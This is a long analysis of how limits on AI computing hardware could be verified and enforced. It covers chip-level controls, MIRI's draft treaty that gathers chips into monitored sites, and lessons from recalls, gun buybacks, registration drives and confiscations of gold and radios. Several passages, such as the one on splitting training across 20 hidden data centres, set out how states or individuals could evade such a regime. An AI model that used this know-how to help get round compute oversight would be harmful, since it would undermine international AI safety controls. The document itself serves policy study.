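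The prototypes that Petrie and Aarne described in April 2025 were at an early stage. One device monitored chips by measuring their power use in detail. Another group had built an enclosure that detects intrusions with radio waves, but had tested it only against metal probes. A finished product would have to combine a trusted processor, access to the chip's data and an enclosure that can survive years of heat. The upper half of the one-to-three-year range is therefore more plausible than the lower half.

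Installing the controls would be a smaller problem than designing them. A million chips, at eight per server, fill 125,000 servers. If a technician needs four hours for each server, the job takes 500,000 hours, or about a year's work for 300 people. If a retrofit were ready in 2029, most of the chips sold in 2026 would still be in working order.

### MIRI's plan to gather the chips

MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025 controls the building because nobody can yet rely on controls in the chip. Scher and colleagues believe that gathering chips into monitored sites is currently the only feasible choice, short of destroying them. The draft has these main rules:

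- Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s has to be in a facility declared to an international technical body.
- Chips count as a group if they are in the same place, have links faster than 25 gigabits a second between them, or work on the same job over a network.
- Governments have 120 days to find these groups, move them into declared facilities and submit a register with each chip's type, location and, where possible, serial number. They then update the register at least every 90 days.
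- Owners need approval to move chips and have to give 14 days' notice, except in emergencies.
- Broken chips count as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction.

Inspectors would monitor the declared facilities continuously. If they could not establish that a chip was doing permitted work, the operator would have to switch it off. The draft also suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any site within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights.

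Most large data centres would stay where they are. Sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could become monitored facilities if the operator could make them secure enough. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 would have to move to monitored sites. The draft is less specific about clusters between those sizes. Owners would keep their chips and use them remotely, as customers of cloud companies already do.

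The 120-day deadline is ambitious, and Scher and colleagues discuss a staged version. Sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents would have 10 days, those with more than 10,000 would have another 30 days, and smaller ones would follow. This would suit inspectors who are still building capacity, but it would also give governments more opportunity to hide chips.

The draft leaves ordinary consumer devices alone. Scher and colleagues chose the limit of 16 H100s partly because very few individuals own that much hardware, and the limit of 25 gigabits a second because home internet connections are slower. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and they consider such monitoring morally undesirable. But the rules cover any hardware that somebody can adapt for AI, so they would apply to a warehouse with more than 160 average gaming cards. Governments would also have to make "reasonable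 efforts" to notice people buying chips and assembling them into new clusters.

### An example with one million chips

The following example estimates the work involved for one million H100s, eight to a server. The distribution of chips across sites is invented, with most in a few large buildings.

| Type of site | Number of sites | Chips at each | Total chips | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 14 | 50,000 | 700,000 | Stay |
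| Medium | 40 | 5,000 | 200,000 | Stay, with better security |
| Small | 500 | 200 | 100,000 | Move to the large and medium sites |

This leaves 54 sites to monitor. Each small site has 25 servers. If a packed server weighs 170 kilograms, each site's servers weigh a little over 4 tonnes and fit in one lorry, so the move takes 500 trips. If a team of two inspectors and four technicians spends three days on each trip, the work takes 1,500 team-days. If the 120-day deadline allows 80 working days, this requires 19 teams, or 38 inspectors and 76 technicians.

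Inspectors also have to record the 112,500 servers that stay. If a pair of inspectors can check and seal a server in 15 minutes, 50 pairs working seven hours a day can finish in the same 80 days. Sealing these and the servers that move takes 125,000 seals, more than five times the number the IAEA uses worldwide.

The number of permanent staff needed depends on how little the governments trust each other. Suppose two rival governments each want one inspector on duty day and night at a medium site and two at a large one. Filling one post around the clock takes about five people, so a medium site needs 10 inspectors and a large one needs 20. For 40 medium sites and 14 large ones, the total is 680. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. At that rate, 108 people would be enough for all 54 sites.

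Supplying electricity is the hardest part of moving the chips. Each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the building's power use, so the 100,000 chips that move need 140 megawatts at their new sites. This would raise power use at the 54 sites by 11%, and few data centres have that much to spare. Scher and colleagues expect to locate large data centres in days or weeks, but accept that gathering the chips could take longer because operators may have to build more capacity. Some chips would have to stay in sealed storage until there is enough power for them.

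The number of inspectors could grow more slowly than the number of chips, because many of the world's chips are in much larger sites than these. Placing 20 inspectors at each of the 86 data centres on Epoch AI's list would require 1,720 people.

Small clusters could make the plan unmanageable. If a tenth of a world stock of 40 million H100-equivalents were in clusters of 200, governments would have to find 20,000 clusters and supply 5.6 gigawatts of power at their new sites. Nobody has published a reliable figure for the share of the stock in small clusters.

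### Trust, lost capacity and small clusters

Rival governments would have to trust whatever devices they installed. China would not accept a processor that only Americans had inspected, since it might contain a hidden way to steal models or switch off chips, and the United States would not accept a processor that only China had inspected. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes making the whole design public and allowing all sides to monitor production. Inspectors could pick finished chips at random and compare them with the published design. Each device could also contain three processors from different makers and use the result that the majority produced, so that one compromised processor could not decide the outcome.

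These measures could work for the processor, which can be small and simple, but they are less convincing for the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne note that makers of secure enclosures publish little about how theirs work, probably because secrecy is part of the protection. A public design would lack that protection, so it would have to withstand attackers who knew how it worked.

Monitoring by cameras and resident inspectors requires less trust in new technology, but it can't rule out a secret site elsewhere. To check for secret sites, MIRI's draft relies heavily on intelligence agencies, sales records and whistleblowers.

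Operators would also lose some computing capacity. Petrie and Aarne guess that operators would consider a cost increase significant at 1–2% in normal circumstances, at 5% if regulations required it, and at 20% if there was high-level support. They estimate that encrypting all traffic between an H100 and the wider network would take about 0.5% of the chip's computing power, compared with about 3% for the internal links and about 11% for everything sent to and from its memory. On this measure, most operators would therefore accept modified network cards, but full memory encryption would need strong political backing.

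The loss under MIRI's draft would be much greater for some companies. Scher and colleagues argue that having to use one's chips remotely isn't too burdensome, and that monitoring lets owners keep using chips that might be destroyed under a stricter agreement. This is reasonable for a company that runs existing models, but a company that bought 100,000 chips to train new ones would lose its main reason for having them.

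Clusters below the limit would remain outside the system. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach the banned level of 10^24 operations, which they think is slow enough to be impractical. The earlier estimate of five years assumed slower, more precise arithmetic. They also admit that the limit would be hard to enforce. A site with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 is probably fairly easy, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect that fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

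A government could try to avoid detection by dividing a large project among several hidden sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 100,000 H100s split among 20 data centres, with 5,000 in each. Each site would need only about 6 megawatts, probably too little to attract attention. Even if training across the sites cost 30% more, a state could afford it. They therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for suspicious buildings. Tracking works better for new chips than for the millions already sold.

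The limit would also have to fall as algorithms improved. Both MIRI reports cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that takes 16 H100s today would take 0.6 of an H100 after three years, about as much as two top gaming cards. Scher and colleagues propose banning research that would make training much more efficient, and research into training across scattered sites. They dislike the idea but consider it necessary. The limit of 16 H100s therefore depends on governments also being able to control what researchers work on, which is harder to check than the contents of a building.

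### Few sites, and power over them

Gathering chips is feasible because a few large owners hold most of them. These owners already have guarded buildings, inventories and trained technicians, and they need power connections and permits that a government can withhold.

Home computers have none of these advantages. It takes 10 million average gaming cards to equal a million H100s, and those cards would be in nearly as many homes. If the 680 inspectors from the example each visited ten homes a day, they would need almost seven years of working days to see every card once. A visit would show only that the card was there that day. Taps and modified network cards would achieve little because most home PCs are not part of a cluster. Few people would want to keep their gaming PC in a government facility.

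Concentrating chips in data centres makes them easy to monitor and to shut down. Scher and colleagues count the ease of shutdown as an advantage, because it could deter a country from breaking the agreement and racing to build a superintelligence. One possible control they list would let the treaty's Executive Council disable chips remotely if it cannot verify compliance. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, each with a veto.

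Whoever ran the system could also decide who was allowed to compete. The technical body could permit training runs above the limit for activities its director considered safe, unless a council member objected. Military and intelligence sites could have less intrusive inspections. A government might therefore keep abilities it denied its own companies and citizens.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that an authoritarian government could abuse centralised chips and monitoring, but argue that the present course is more dangerous because it could leave superintelligence in the hands of one to ten people. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards. Baker and colleagues also warn that verification can concentrate power, and propose requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

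Shared control would do little to protect an opposition party, a small company or a country without a seat on the council. If the members agreed to shut out a challenger, its chips would already be in a building where inspectors could have them switched off.

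## Recalls, buybacks and registration drives

A government can't inspect every home with a gaming PC, but it can ask or pay owners to hand in their graphics cards. No government seems to have tried this to restrict computing. The closest evidence comes from manufacturers' recalls of processors, phones and cars, and from government gun buybacks.

Regulators need to know what share of the existing stock people hand in. Officials can easily count what they receive, but they often have only a rough estimate of how much people owned to begin with. If that estimate is too low, the share will look higher than it is.

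### Three product recalls

In November 1994 a mathematics professor publicised a flaw in Intel's Pentium processor that made it give wrong answers to some calculations. Intel estimated that a user would see one error every 27,000 years, while IBM thought spreadsheet users might see one every 24 days. At first Intel replaced chips only for customers who could show that the flaw might affect their work. On 20 December it gave in and offered everyone a free replacement.

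Few people at home took up the offer. Almost four months later, Hill (1995) reported industry estimates in *Computers*, a Wall Street Journal article, that 1–3% of consumers were asking for a new chip, compared with about 25% for company machines. In total, owners were replacing the chips in about half a million of the 5.5 million flawed computers, or less than 10%. Intel gave out no figures, so these estimates came from PC makers and retailers.

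Consumers owned more than two-thirds of the machines, so companies must have accounted for about four-fifths or more of the replacements. Companies had support staff to arrange the work, and PC makers would send a technician to some customers with ten or more identical machines. Most consumers had to fit the chip themselves or take the computer to a service centre.

Replacing and writing off the chips cost Intel $475 million before tax, according to its 1994 annual report. About half of that was for 1.5 million chips Intel had not yet sold, according to Hill.

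Samsung's recall of the Galaxy Note7, a phone whose battery could catch fire, was far more successful. Samsung recalled about 1 million of the phones in the United States in September 2016, a few weeks after they went on sale. Some of the replacements also caught fire, and in October Samsung expanded the recall to about 1.9 million phones, according to *Samsung Expands Recall of Galaxy Note7 Smartphones Based on Additional Incidents* (2016), a notice from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission. Samsung offered a refund or a different phone, and most people chose another Samsung phone.

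Samsung also made the remaining phones steadily less useful:

- In November, with nearly 85% of the phones back, Samsung announced an update that stopped them from charging beyond 60% and showed a warning whenever the owner turned on the screen.
- On 9 December, with more than 93% back, Samsung announced another update that would stop them from charging at all.
- By 11 January 2017 the share had passed 96%, according to Mishra (2017), in *More than 96% Galaxy Note 7 units have been returned to Samsung*.

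These percentages mean that owners still had about 285,000, then 133,000, then 76,000 of the 1.9 million phones. Each time, roughly half of the remaining owners returned their phones within about a month. The updates probably helped, but so did the refunds and a ban on taking the phones aboard aircraft. The last 76,000 phones were less of a concern because any that had installed the final update could no longer charge. Samsung expected the recall to reduce its profits worldwide by more than $5 billion.

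The recall of Takata airbags has been much slower, even though the defect kills people. The inflator, which fills the airbag, can explode and throw metal fragments at the driver. Carmakers began recalling the airbags in 2008, and Takata filed for bankruptcy in 2017.

In *Update on the State of the Takata Airbag Recalls*, Buretta (2020), the recalls' independent monitor, reports that by December 2020 carmakers had repaired or otherwise accounted for about 50 million of an estimated 67 million inflators in the United States. In the ten groups of vehicles under recall the longest, the completion rate was 79%, which Buretta calls historically high for cars of that age. Similar campaigns typically stall at about 60% without intensive efforts to reach owners.

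Recalled cars can be hard to trace, even though cars have number plates and a public register of owners. After a recall campaign had repaired 60% of the cars, the registration data was wrong for about half of the rest. Between 20% and 30% of the ownership records for unrepaired older cars changed in a single year, and a car could pass through as many as four owners without the register showing it. Carmakers used insurers, repair shops, utility bills and sightings of number plates to find the owners.

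Most owners cooperated once someone found them. When the monitor's staff knocked on doors in Houston, 85% of the owners they spoke to booked a repair. When owners in these door-to-door trials could have a technician come to them, three-quarters of the completed repairs were done that way. Letters with the state motor vehicle department's logo roughly tripled the repair rate in some states.

More than 4.8 million vehicles still needed their Takata airbags replaced in 2026, down from 6 million two years earlier, according to CARFAX vehicle-history data cited in *Nearly 5 million vehicles need Takata airbags replaced*, an article in the trade newsletter Dealership Guy. Some of that decline came from owners scrapping cars that had not been repaired. At CARFAX's average scrappage rate of 4.5% a year, this would account for about 530,000 of the 1.2 million vehicles no longer counted, and probably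 more, since these cars are old.

Individual carmakers can do better than the average. *Consumer Alert*, from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, reports that the maker of Chrysler and Dodge cars had replaced more than 6.6 million inflators and had about 225,000 vehicles left to repair in February 2026. If each of those vehicles has one or two bad inflators, the company had replaced roughly 94–97% of all the bad inflators. It then told the remaining owners to stop driving the affected vehicles.

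The three recalls differed in what the owner stood to gain, how easily the maker could reach the device, and how old the device was. A gaming card under a restriction regime would be harder to recall than the Note7 on all three counts.

| Device | Share returned or repaired | What the owner gained | How the maker could reach it | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy Note7 | Over 96% in four months | A refund or new phone, and no fire risk | Through the mobile network, with updates that crippled it | Weeks or months |
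| Cars with Takata airbags | 79% of the main groups by 2020 | A safer car | By post or in person, often with an outdated address | About 5–19 years in 2020 |
| Pentium PC | Under 10% in about four months | Protection from an error most users would never see | Mostly through news reports and shops | Under two years |
| Gaming card | Unknown | Money, in exchange for a card that works | Through driver updates that the owner can refuse | New to ten years or more |

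In all three recalls the owner could expect a device at least as good as the old one, or a full refund. Someone who hands in a gaming card to satisfy a regulator gives up something that works well.

### Three gun buybacks

Gun buybacks are a closer comparison because the owner loses something useful and may oppose the law. Australia, New Zealand and Canada each banned certain types of gun after a mass shooting and paid owners to give them up. The Australian figures below are from the Australian National Audit Office's *The Gun Buy-Back Scheme* (1997). New Zealand's gun counts are from *Part 3* of the Office of the Auditor-General's review of the scheme, and its costs are from Newshub's *Two questions remain unanswered following gun buyback scheme* (2020). The Canadian count is from the Government of Canada's *Firearms compensation program for businesses closes* (2026).

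| | Australia, 1996–97 | New Zealand, 2019 | Canada, 2026 (individual owners) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number expected | About 1.5 million | 54,910 to 240,000 | 136,000 |
| Response | About 640,000 surrendered | 61,332 collected or modified | Over 68,000 declared |
| Share | 43% | 26% to 112% | 50% |
| Time for owners to respond | 12 months | Just over 5 months | 10 weeks |
| Paid to owners | A$304 million | NZ$103 million | No final figure |
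| Cost of running the scheme | A$57 million | NZ$35 million | No final figure |

None of the three shares is a reliable compliance rate. Australia's 1.5 million was the sum of estimates by state governments, some of which had no system for licensing owners or registering guns. A survey in July 1996 found that at least 467,000 people owned a gun that the new law would ban. If these owners had an average of 1.4 banned guns each, the buyback recovered nearly all of the guns, but if they had three each, it recovered fewer than half. The Attorney-General's Department did not use the survey to set a target, because it thought people did not yet know the new law well enough to answer accurately. The auditors concluded that this made it difficult to judge whether the scheme had worked, though the department called it an outstanding success.

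New Zealand's police had the same difficulty. Under the old law they licensed owners but kept no record of most individual guns. They estimated that the country had about 1.2 million guns and that the ban covered between 5% and 20% of them, or 60,000 to 240,000. A slightly earlier calculation, by type of gun, gave 54,910. The police recovered more guns than the low estimates, but if the high estimate is right, they missed nearly three-quarters of the banned guns.

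Economists hired by the police to check the estimates had moderate confidence in the total number of guns but little in the share that was illegal. Owners could turn a legal gun into a banned one by adding a large magazine, so better data would not have solved the problem. The Office of the Auditor-General concluded that it could not tell how many owners had complied.

Graphics cards pose a similar problem. A regulator might ban cards with more than a certain amount of memory, but workshops can sometimes add memory to a card below the limit. Clusters are even harder to count against a limit, because an owner can create one with some cables and take it apart again.

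New Zealand had a list of one type of gun, military-style semi-automatics, which required a special endorsement on the owner's licence. The list had 15,037 guns. By February 2020 owners had handed in 10,009, or 67%, and another 4,211 were going through other legal procedures, such as applications to keep a gun for pest control. Together these made up 95% of the list, and police were following up on the remaining 817.

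The list had errors, with totals at different times ranging from 13,175 to 15,037. The gun owners on it had also already accepted closer supervision, so they may have been unusually law-abiding. Even so, the police could telephone these owners directly and knew how many of their guns were missing. For guns not on the list, the police had to hope that owners saw the advertising.

New Zealand's buyback also took a lot of work. Police held 605 collection events, each typically needing at least 16 police staff and nine contractors. The NZ$35 million running cost was almost double the original estimate and came to about NZ$570 a gun. Many owners gave up guns in good condition. Assessors graded 58% of the guns as new or nearly new and only 2% as poor.

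Canada's results are still incomplete. The government banned many models in May 2020 and added more in 2024 and 2025, but individual owners could not apply for compensation until January 2026. Canada had abolished its national register of ordinary rifles and shotguns in 2012, so it had no full list of the guns it banned. The Government of Canada's *Declaration period for the Assault-Style Firearms Compensation Program closing* (2026) reports that 37,869 owners had declared more than 67,000 guns by the end of March. The total later passed 68,000.

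The figure of 136,000 comes from *Bilan du gouvernement Carney en matière de contrôle des armes à feu* (2026), an assessment by the gun-control group PolySeSouvient. It is the number of guns the government had planned to buy from individuals, so the true stock may be larger.

A declaration is also only a promise to hand over a gun. PolySeSouvient reports that laws in Alberta and Saskatchewan stopped the programme from operating there, which left about 8,600 declared guns with their owners. Excluding these guns, the declared share falls to 44% of the planned purchases. *Find 41% Of Banned Firearms* (Blacklock's Reporter, 2026) cites government records for a figure of 41%, which would fit if it uses the same total. By November, the government had not published the number of guns it had collected.

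*Public Safety Canada lists $58.4 million in buyback payouts to gun owners*, an article from the partisan outlet Rebel News, cites a single entry for individuals in an official disclosure. The disclosure does not specify the period it covers.

Businesses, which the Canadian programme handles separately, gave up more than 12,000 guns in a first phase and claimed compensation for over 61,900 more in a second. The total, about 73,900, is more than all individual owners declared. A gun shop has an inventory and cannot legally sell banned stock, so compensation is the best it can get. Companies also accounted for most of the replacements in the Pentium recall.

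The timetable of Canada's 2020 gun ban would be a serious problem for a regime aimed at chips. The Supreme Court agreed in March 2026 to hear a challenge to the ban, and the government extended its amnesty until 90 days after the decision, which is expected in 2027. Owners who did not apply for compensation can therefore keep their guns for about seven years after the ban without risking prosecution. A gaming card bought in 2020 would be near the end of its useful life for AI by then.

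### Registering guns without taking them

A regulator could ask owners to register their hardware instead of surrendering it. Owners might accept this more readily, since they would keep the device and only have to fill in a form. Connecticut and New York tried registration with semi-automatic rifles after a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut in December 2012. In 2013, both states banned new sales of many such rifles and let existing owners keep theirs if they registered them.

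In Connecticut, owners had registered about 50,000 rifles by the deadline at the start of 2014. Estimates at the time of how many remained unregistered, some from the gun industry, ranged from 50,000 to 350,000. By those estimates, owners had registered between about one-eighth and one-half of the rifles.

In New York, about 24,000 people registered some 44,500 guns by the state's deadline in April 2014. The state released the figures only in 2015, after a lawsuit. Gun groups claimed that New Yorkers owned about a million guns covered by the law, which would mean that about 4% were registered. Those groups opposed the law and had reason to make it look like a failure, so the true share may be much higher.

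Comparing registrations by population avoids the need to estimate how many guns people owned. Connecticut registered about 14 guns per 1,000 residents, and New York registered a little over two. Lower gun ownership in New York may explain some of the gap. Open resistance may also have contributed, since a number of county sheriffs there said they would not enforce the law.

Some owners who did not register may have obeyed the law in another way, by selling the rifle out of state or replacing parts such as the stock so that the ban no longer covered it. New Zealand offered a similar choice, paying gunsmiths up to NZ$300 to modify a gun permanently. Owners had used this option for 2,717 guns by late December 2019.

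Many gun owners also said they feared that a register would later serve as a list for confiscation. Owners of graphics cards might have the same fear if a government announced a census and a possible ban in the same year. New Zealand's list was so useful because it existed before anyone proposed to take the guns. A regulator who wants a register of consumer cards would probably get more from recording shop sales, which doesn't depend on owners coming forward but would miss cards already sold.

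### A buyback of gaming cards

Suppose one or more governments offer to buy the more powerful gaming cards sold in the last three years. At the sales rates assumed earlier, the stock is 30 million cards: 24 million upper-middle cards with 0.15 H100-equivalents each, and 6 million top cards with 0.4 each. Together they have 6 million H100-equivalents, an average of 0.2 per card.

This estimate assumes resale prices of $500 for an upper-middle card and $1,500 for a top one, with a weighted average of $700. Graphics cards can be sent by post and don't need armed guards, so a running cost of $50 per card is plausible, well below New Zealand's. The table uses three return rates and assumes that owners are equally likely to return either type of card.

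| Share returned | Cards bought | Total cost | Cards left | H100-equivalents left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 million | $2.25 billion | 27 million | 5.4 million |
| 40% | 12 million | $9 billion | 18 million | 3.6 million |
| 80% | 24 million | $18 billion | 6 million | 1.2 million |

The lowest rate is about what Intel achieved, and the highest is close to what Takata reached after years of letters and visits. The middle rate is near the shares for Australia and Canada, though those figures are weak. It is the most reasonable guess for a scheme that pays a fair price and has some legal force. A purely voluntary offer might do worse, since the gun owners knew that keeping their guns would eventually be a crime.

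Owners of the best cards are the least likely to sell. If the 24 million cards returned in the 80% case were all upper-middle ones, the 6 million left would have the computing power of 2.4 million H100s. The scheme would have collected 80% of the cards but only 60% of the computing power.

The price is unlikely to stay at $700. Old A100 servers tripled in price in China when new supplies ran out, and a ban on uncontrolled gaming cards could have a similar effect. If prices tripled, the government would have to offer about $25 billion for 12 million cards, or owners would sell to other buyers.

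That person could be someone the regime wants to stop. A cluster with a nominal computing power of 10,000 H100-equivalents needs 50,000 of these cards, which would cost $35 million. If a buyback collected 40% of all cards, 50,000 would be less than 0.3% of those still in private hands. Offering owners $100 more per card than the government does would add only $5 million. Reaching MIRI's proposed limit of 16 H100-equivalents takes 80 cards, or $56,000. Slow connections still make such a cluster much worse for training than its nominal computing power suggests, but the buyback would do little to prevent anyone from building it.

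A gamer who gets $700 for an old card in a buyback will often spend it on a newer one. In the 40% case, the scheme removes 2.4 million H100-equivalents. If half of the sellers use the money to buy a card of 0.3 H100-equivalents that they would not otherwise have bought, they add 1.8 million, and the government has spent $9 billion to remove a net 0.6 million. If more than two-thirds do so, total computing power goes up.

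The effect of a buyback depends on whether the new cards that sellers buy have working controls. If they do, each purchase helps replace uncontrolled computing power with controlled computing power, which is the aim of the regime. A government should therefore get controls into new cards before it starts buying old ones. It could also offer a controlled card instead of cash, much as Samsung offered replacement phones. If consumer cards remain exempt from controls, the scheme mostly subsidises upgrades.

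Sellers will also look for ways to profit from the price list. Australia's scheme drew in weapons its planners had not thought of, including 22 aircraft cannon, for which the Northern Territory paid A$460,000, and 5 tonnes of machine-gun parts from one dealer, worth about A$2 million. The Australian National Audit Office estimated that states spent at least A$7.5 million on items outside the original law. A card scheme could attract broken cards, fakes and imports from countries where cards are cheaper. Staff would therefore have to test each card and perhaps ask for proof that the seller owned it before a certain date.

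Data-centre chips would be easier to collect but far more expensive. The gaming cards in this example cost $3,500 per H100-equivalent, before running costs. Even at $10,000 each, well under the price of a new H100, buying the world's stock of about 40 million H100-equivalents would cost $400 billion. Cloud companies would probably also claim compensation for lost future income, as 480 Australian gun dealers or their businesses did for lost trade. A government has cheaper options for these owners, such as leaving the chips in place and inspecting them.

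A buyback of consumer cards works best on owners who don't much mind giving them up, and those owners are the least likely to misuse the cards. It could still make used cards scarcer and leave fewer for a later ban to cover. Most of the owners the controls are aimed at will refuse even a fair price, and a government would have to threaten punishment to get their cards.

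## Confiscation and bans on use

A government that can't buy a device can order its owner to surrender it, or let the owner keep it but criminalize a particular use. Confiscation is simpler to enforce, because possession alone proves the offence. A ban on use takes less from owners, but the police have to find out what people are doing with their machines.

No government seems to have confiscated ordinary computers on a large scale to limit computing. But governments have confiscated gold and radios, registered typewriters, and banned cryptocurrency mining. Those attempts give some idea of how owners respond to threats.

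### Gold in the United States, 1933

On 5 April 1933, during a banking crisis, President Franklin Roosevelt ordered Americans to deliver their gold to the Federal Reserve by 1 May. The order covered coins, bars and gold certificates, which were paper money that holders could exchange for gold. Each person could keep $100 worth, and the order exempted rare coins and trades that used gold. Owners received ordinary money at the official price of $20.67 an ounce. Time reported in 1933 that federal officials had begun a nationwide hunt for hoarders, who faced up to ten years in prison and a $10,000 fine. In December the Treasury withdrew the $100 allowance, and it later set a final deadline of 17 January 1934.

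The evidence is better than it is for most confiscations, because the government had minted the coins and published monthly estimates of how many were still outstanding.

| End of month | Gold coin outside the Treasury and Federal Reserve |
|---|---|
| February 1933 | $571 million |
| March 1933, just before the order | $367 million |
| April 1933 | $335 million |
| December 1933 | $311 million |
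| January 1934 | $287 million |

Holders returned half of the gold coin in eleven months, but mostly in March, before the order. Roosevelt had already stopped banks from paying out gold, and the Federal Reserve had announced that it would list people who had recently withdrawn gold and not returned it. After the order, holders gave up only $80 million of the remaining $367 million, or 22%. The $100 allowance made it legal to keep some of the rest until December. But the totals include coin held by commercial banks, which had little choice but to comply, so the rate for ordinary owners was probably lower.

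It is hard to believe, as official statisticians assumed, that most of the missing $287 million in coin was lost, abroad or in collections. Generous estimates put losses at about $13 million and unrecorded exports at about $80 million. That leaves $194 million in American hands, or about 40% of the coin actually in the country in February 1933. People turned in less than $12 million of it between June 1934 and June 1960.

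Gold certificates came back faster than coin. The amount outstanding fell by 73% between February 1933 and January 1934, from $649 million to $178 million. By 12 September 1934 the Treasury Department (1934) had received about $72 million in certificates under its December order, compared with $29 million in coin. Banks held many of the certificates, which helps explain the difference. Unlike a coin, a certificate was also worth gold only as long as the Treasury agreed to redeem it.

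Keeping gold coins became profitable at the end of January 1934, when the government raised the price of gold to $35 an ounce. Someone who had hidden $1,000 in coins gained $690 on paper. Leaving aside the threat of prison, a $10,000 fine outweighed that gain only if the chance of being caught was more than about 7%. The Treasury had also reserved the right to pay little or nothing for gold turned in after the deadline, which gave anyone who had missed it a reason to stay quiet.

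Owners who had left their gold in a bank were in a much weaker position. Frederick Campbell, a New York lawyer, had 27 gold bars in the vaults of Chase National Bank. When he asked for them in September 1933, the bank refused and prosecutors charged him. The prosecution failed on a technicality, but the government still took the gold.

A coin can stay hidden for decades. The U.S. Mint set out to melt all 445,500 of its $20 coins dated 1933, but someone stole a few first. An investigation that began in 1944 recovered nine over the next ten years. A tenth turned up in 1996, and in 2004 ten more turned up with the family of a Philadelphia jeweller. These coins were stolen, but coins that owners withheld despite the order would have been just as easy to hide.

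The missing gold did little harm to Roosevelt's policy, because he wanted to raise the price of gold and lower the value of the dollar, and the government already held most of the country's monetary gold. A regime that has to prevent even a single forbidden act could not tolerate the same rate of evasion.

### Radios in the occupied Netherlands

On 13 May 1943 the German authorities in the Netherlands ordered civilians to hand in their radios. They wanted to stop people listening to Radio Oranje, a programme the exiled Dutch government broadcast from London. The public notice, described in Paul Budde History's *War Year 1943*, covered spare parts as well as complete sets. It gave dates for handing them in, and required a card with the owner's name and a list of stock from shops. Anyone who kept a radio risked a heavy fine or death, according to Crypto Museum.

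Many people disobeyed, as Anne Frank House's *Radio Oranje* notes, but the evidence for how many is weak. *Beschlagnahmung Radiogeräte*, a page on a website about Curt Bloch, a German Jewish writer who hid in the Netherlands, says there were 1.2 million sets and the Germans took 840,000, but it gives no source for either figure. By those figures, the Germans took 70% of the sets and 360,000 stayed in hiding.

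The total of 1.2 million is especially doubtful. The Dutch post office had registered over a million radio connections in the 1930s, according to *Meer dan miljoen radio's in Nederland*, but that number included households that received programmes by wire and may not have owned a radio. If the 1.2 million also includes such households, owners surrendered more than 70% of their radios, but the share would be lower if many people had never registered theirs.

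Even an accurate count of surrendered radios would overstate the effect of the confiscation, because owners handed in their worst sets. Anne Frank wrote in her diary in June 1943 that people all over the country were looking for old radios to hand in so that they could keep their own (*WW2 Clandestine Dutch Receivers*, 2018). On 4 June, an Amsterdam typist wrote in her diary that the Germans kept warning against the trade in old sets and insisting that surrendered ones had to work (*Typiste, 28 jaar*). She guessed that the Germans had too much to sort through, and planned to hand in nothing unless the checks became strict.

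Owners of graphics cards could do the same. Someone with a mainstream card of 0.06 H100-equivalents and a top card of 0.4 could hand in the mainstream card, be recorded as having complied, and keep 87% of their computing power.

Other people hid their radios well or made new ones. *Onzichtbaar verzet rond Amersfoort in WO2* (Krijger, 2025) describes a family that buried its radio in a sealed zinc box and used it again after the war. Crypto Museum reports that people secretly built small receivers from parts obtained illegally. Secretly building a modern GPU would be much harder, because only a few factories in the world can make them.

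The authorities seem to have used shop records to look for missing sets. EHRI's *Stukken betreffende het in beslag nemen van radiotoestellen*, an entry in a catalogue of Holocaust-era archives, lists a file from 1943–44 that combines papers on the seizures with registers of radio sales. The authorities also raided homes. The Wanganui Chronicle's *NAZI POLICE RAIDS* (1943), a New Zealand newspaper article, reported so many arrests for hiding radios and people that the Dutch appeared to be ignoring German orders. It added that Dutch broadcasters in London often pointed out that Germany could never send enough police to enforce those orders.

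An Allied newspaper had an obvious reason to print that in wartime, and later accounts may be biased in the same direction. Kuitenbrouwer (2019) writes in *The battle for neutrality* that historians have paid relatively little attention to Dutch-language wartime radio, and that Loe de Jong, who wrote the standard history of the occupation, had been one of Radio Oranje's main editors.

If 360,000 sets did survive, there was still one for every 25 people, and listeners could pass the news on to friends and neighbours. Confiscating 70% of the radios therefore reduced listening without cutting the country off from the news. A forbidden AI model can spread in the same way, because one person who trains it can give copies to everyone else.

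### Soviet radios and Romanian typewriters

In late June 1941, days after the German invasion, the Soviet government ordered its citizens to hand in their radios within five days. It kept the sets until the war ended. In October the party organisation ruled that radios could be used only for collective listening in the presence of "responsible" comrades, according to The World War II Multimedia Database's *World War II Radio in the Soviet Union*. It is unclear how many owners complied, so the case is better evidence of how a state can confiscate devices than of how well confiscation works.

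The Soviet state had several advantages in confiscating radios over the Germans in the Netherlands. Owners already had to register their radios, the police had a large network of informers, and disobedience in wartime could bring severe punishment. Most Soviet listeners also used loudspeakers connected by wire, which carried only official programmes, so the government could take the radios and still reach the public. A regime for AI could similarly confiscate hardware and offer its owners time on computers in monitored facilities.

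Romania's communist government left most typewriters with their owners. A decree that took effect on 28 April 1983 required citizens to register the machines with the police, and its stated purpose was to stop people typing anti-communist leaflets, according to Time's *The Last Page in the Typewriter*. Owners needed permission to keep a typewriter and had to supply a sample of its type every year. Letters wear and shift slightly differently on each machine, so investigators could compare a leaflet with the samples to identify the typewriter used. Old and foreign models were harder to identify.

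Nobody knows how many Romanians kept an unregistered typewriter. The decree lasted until the revolution of December 1989, but this is poor evidence that it worked, since the secret police had many other ways to find dissidents.

The scheme relied on the fact that a typed page carried evidence of the machine that made it, and that a leaflet had to circulate to have any effect. A regulator who found a forbidden AI model would have less evidence of which hardware had produced it. Researchers may be able to tell which generation of chips a developer used, but there is no known trace that would identify the individual chips, as a worn letter could identify a typewriter.

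### China's ban on cryptocurrency mining

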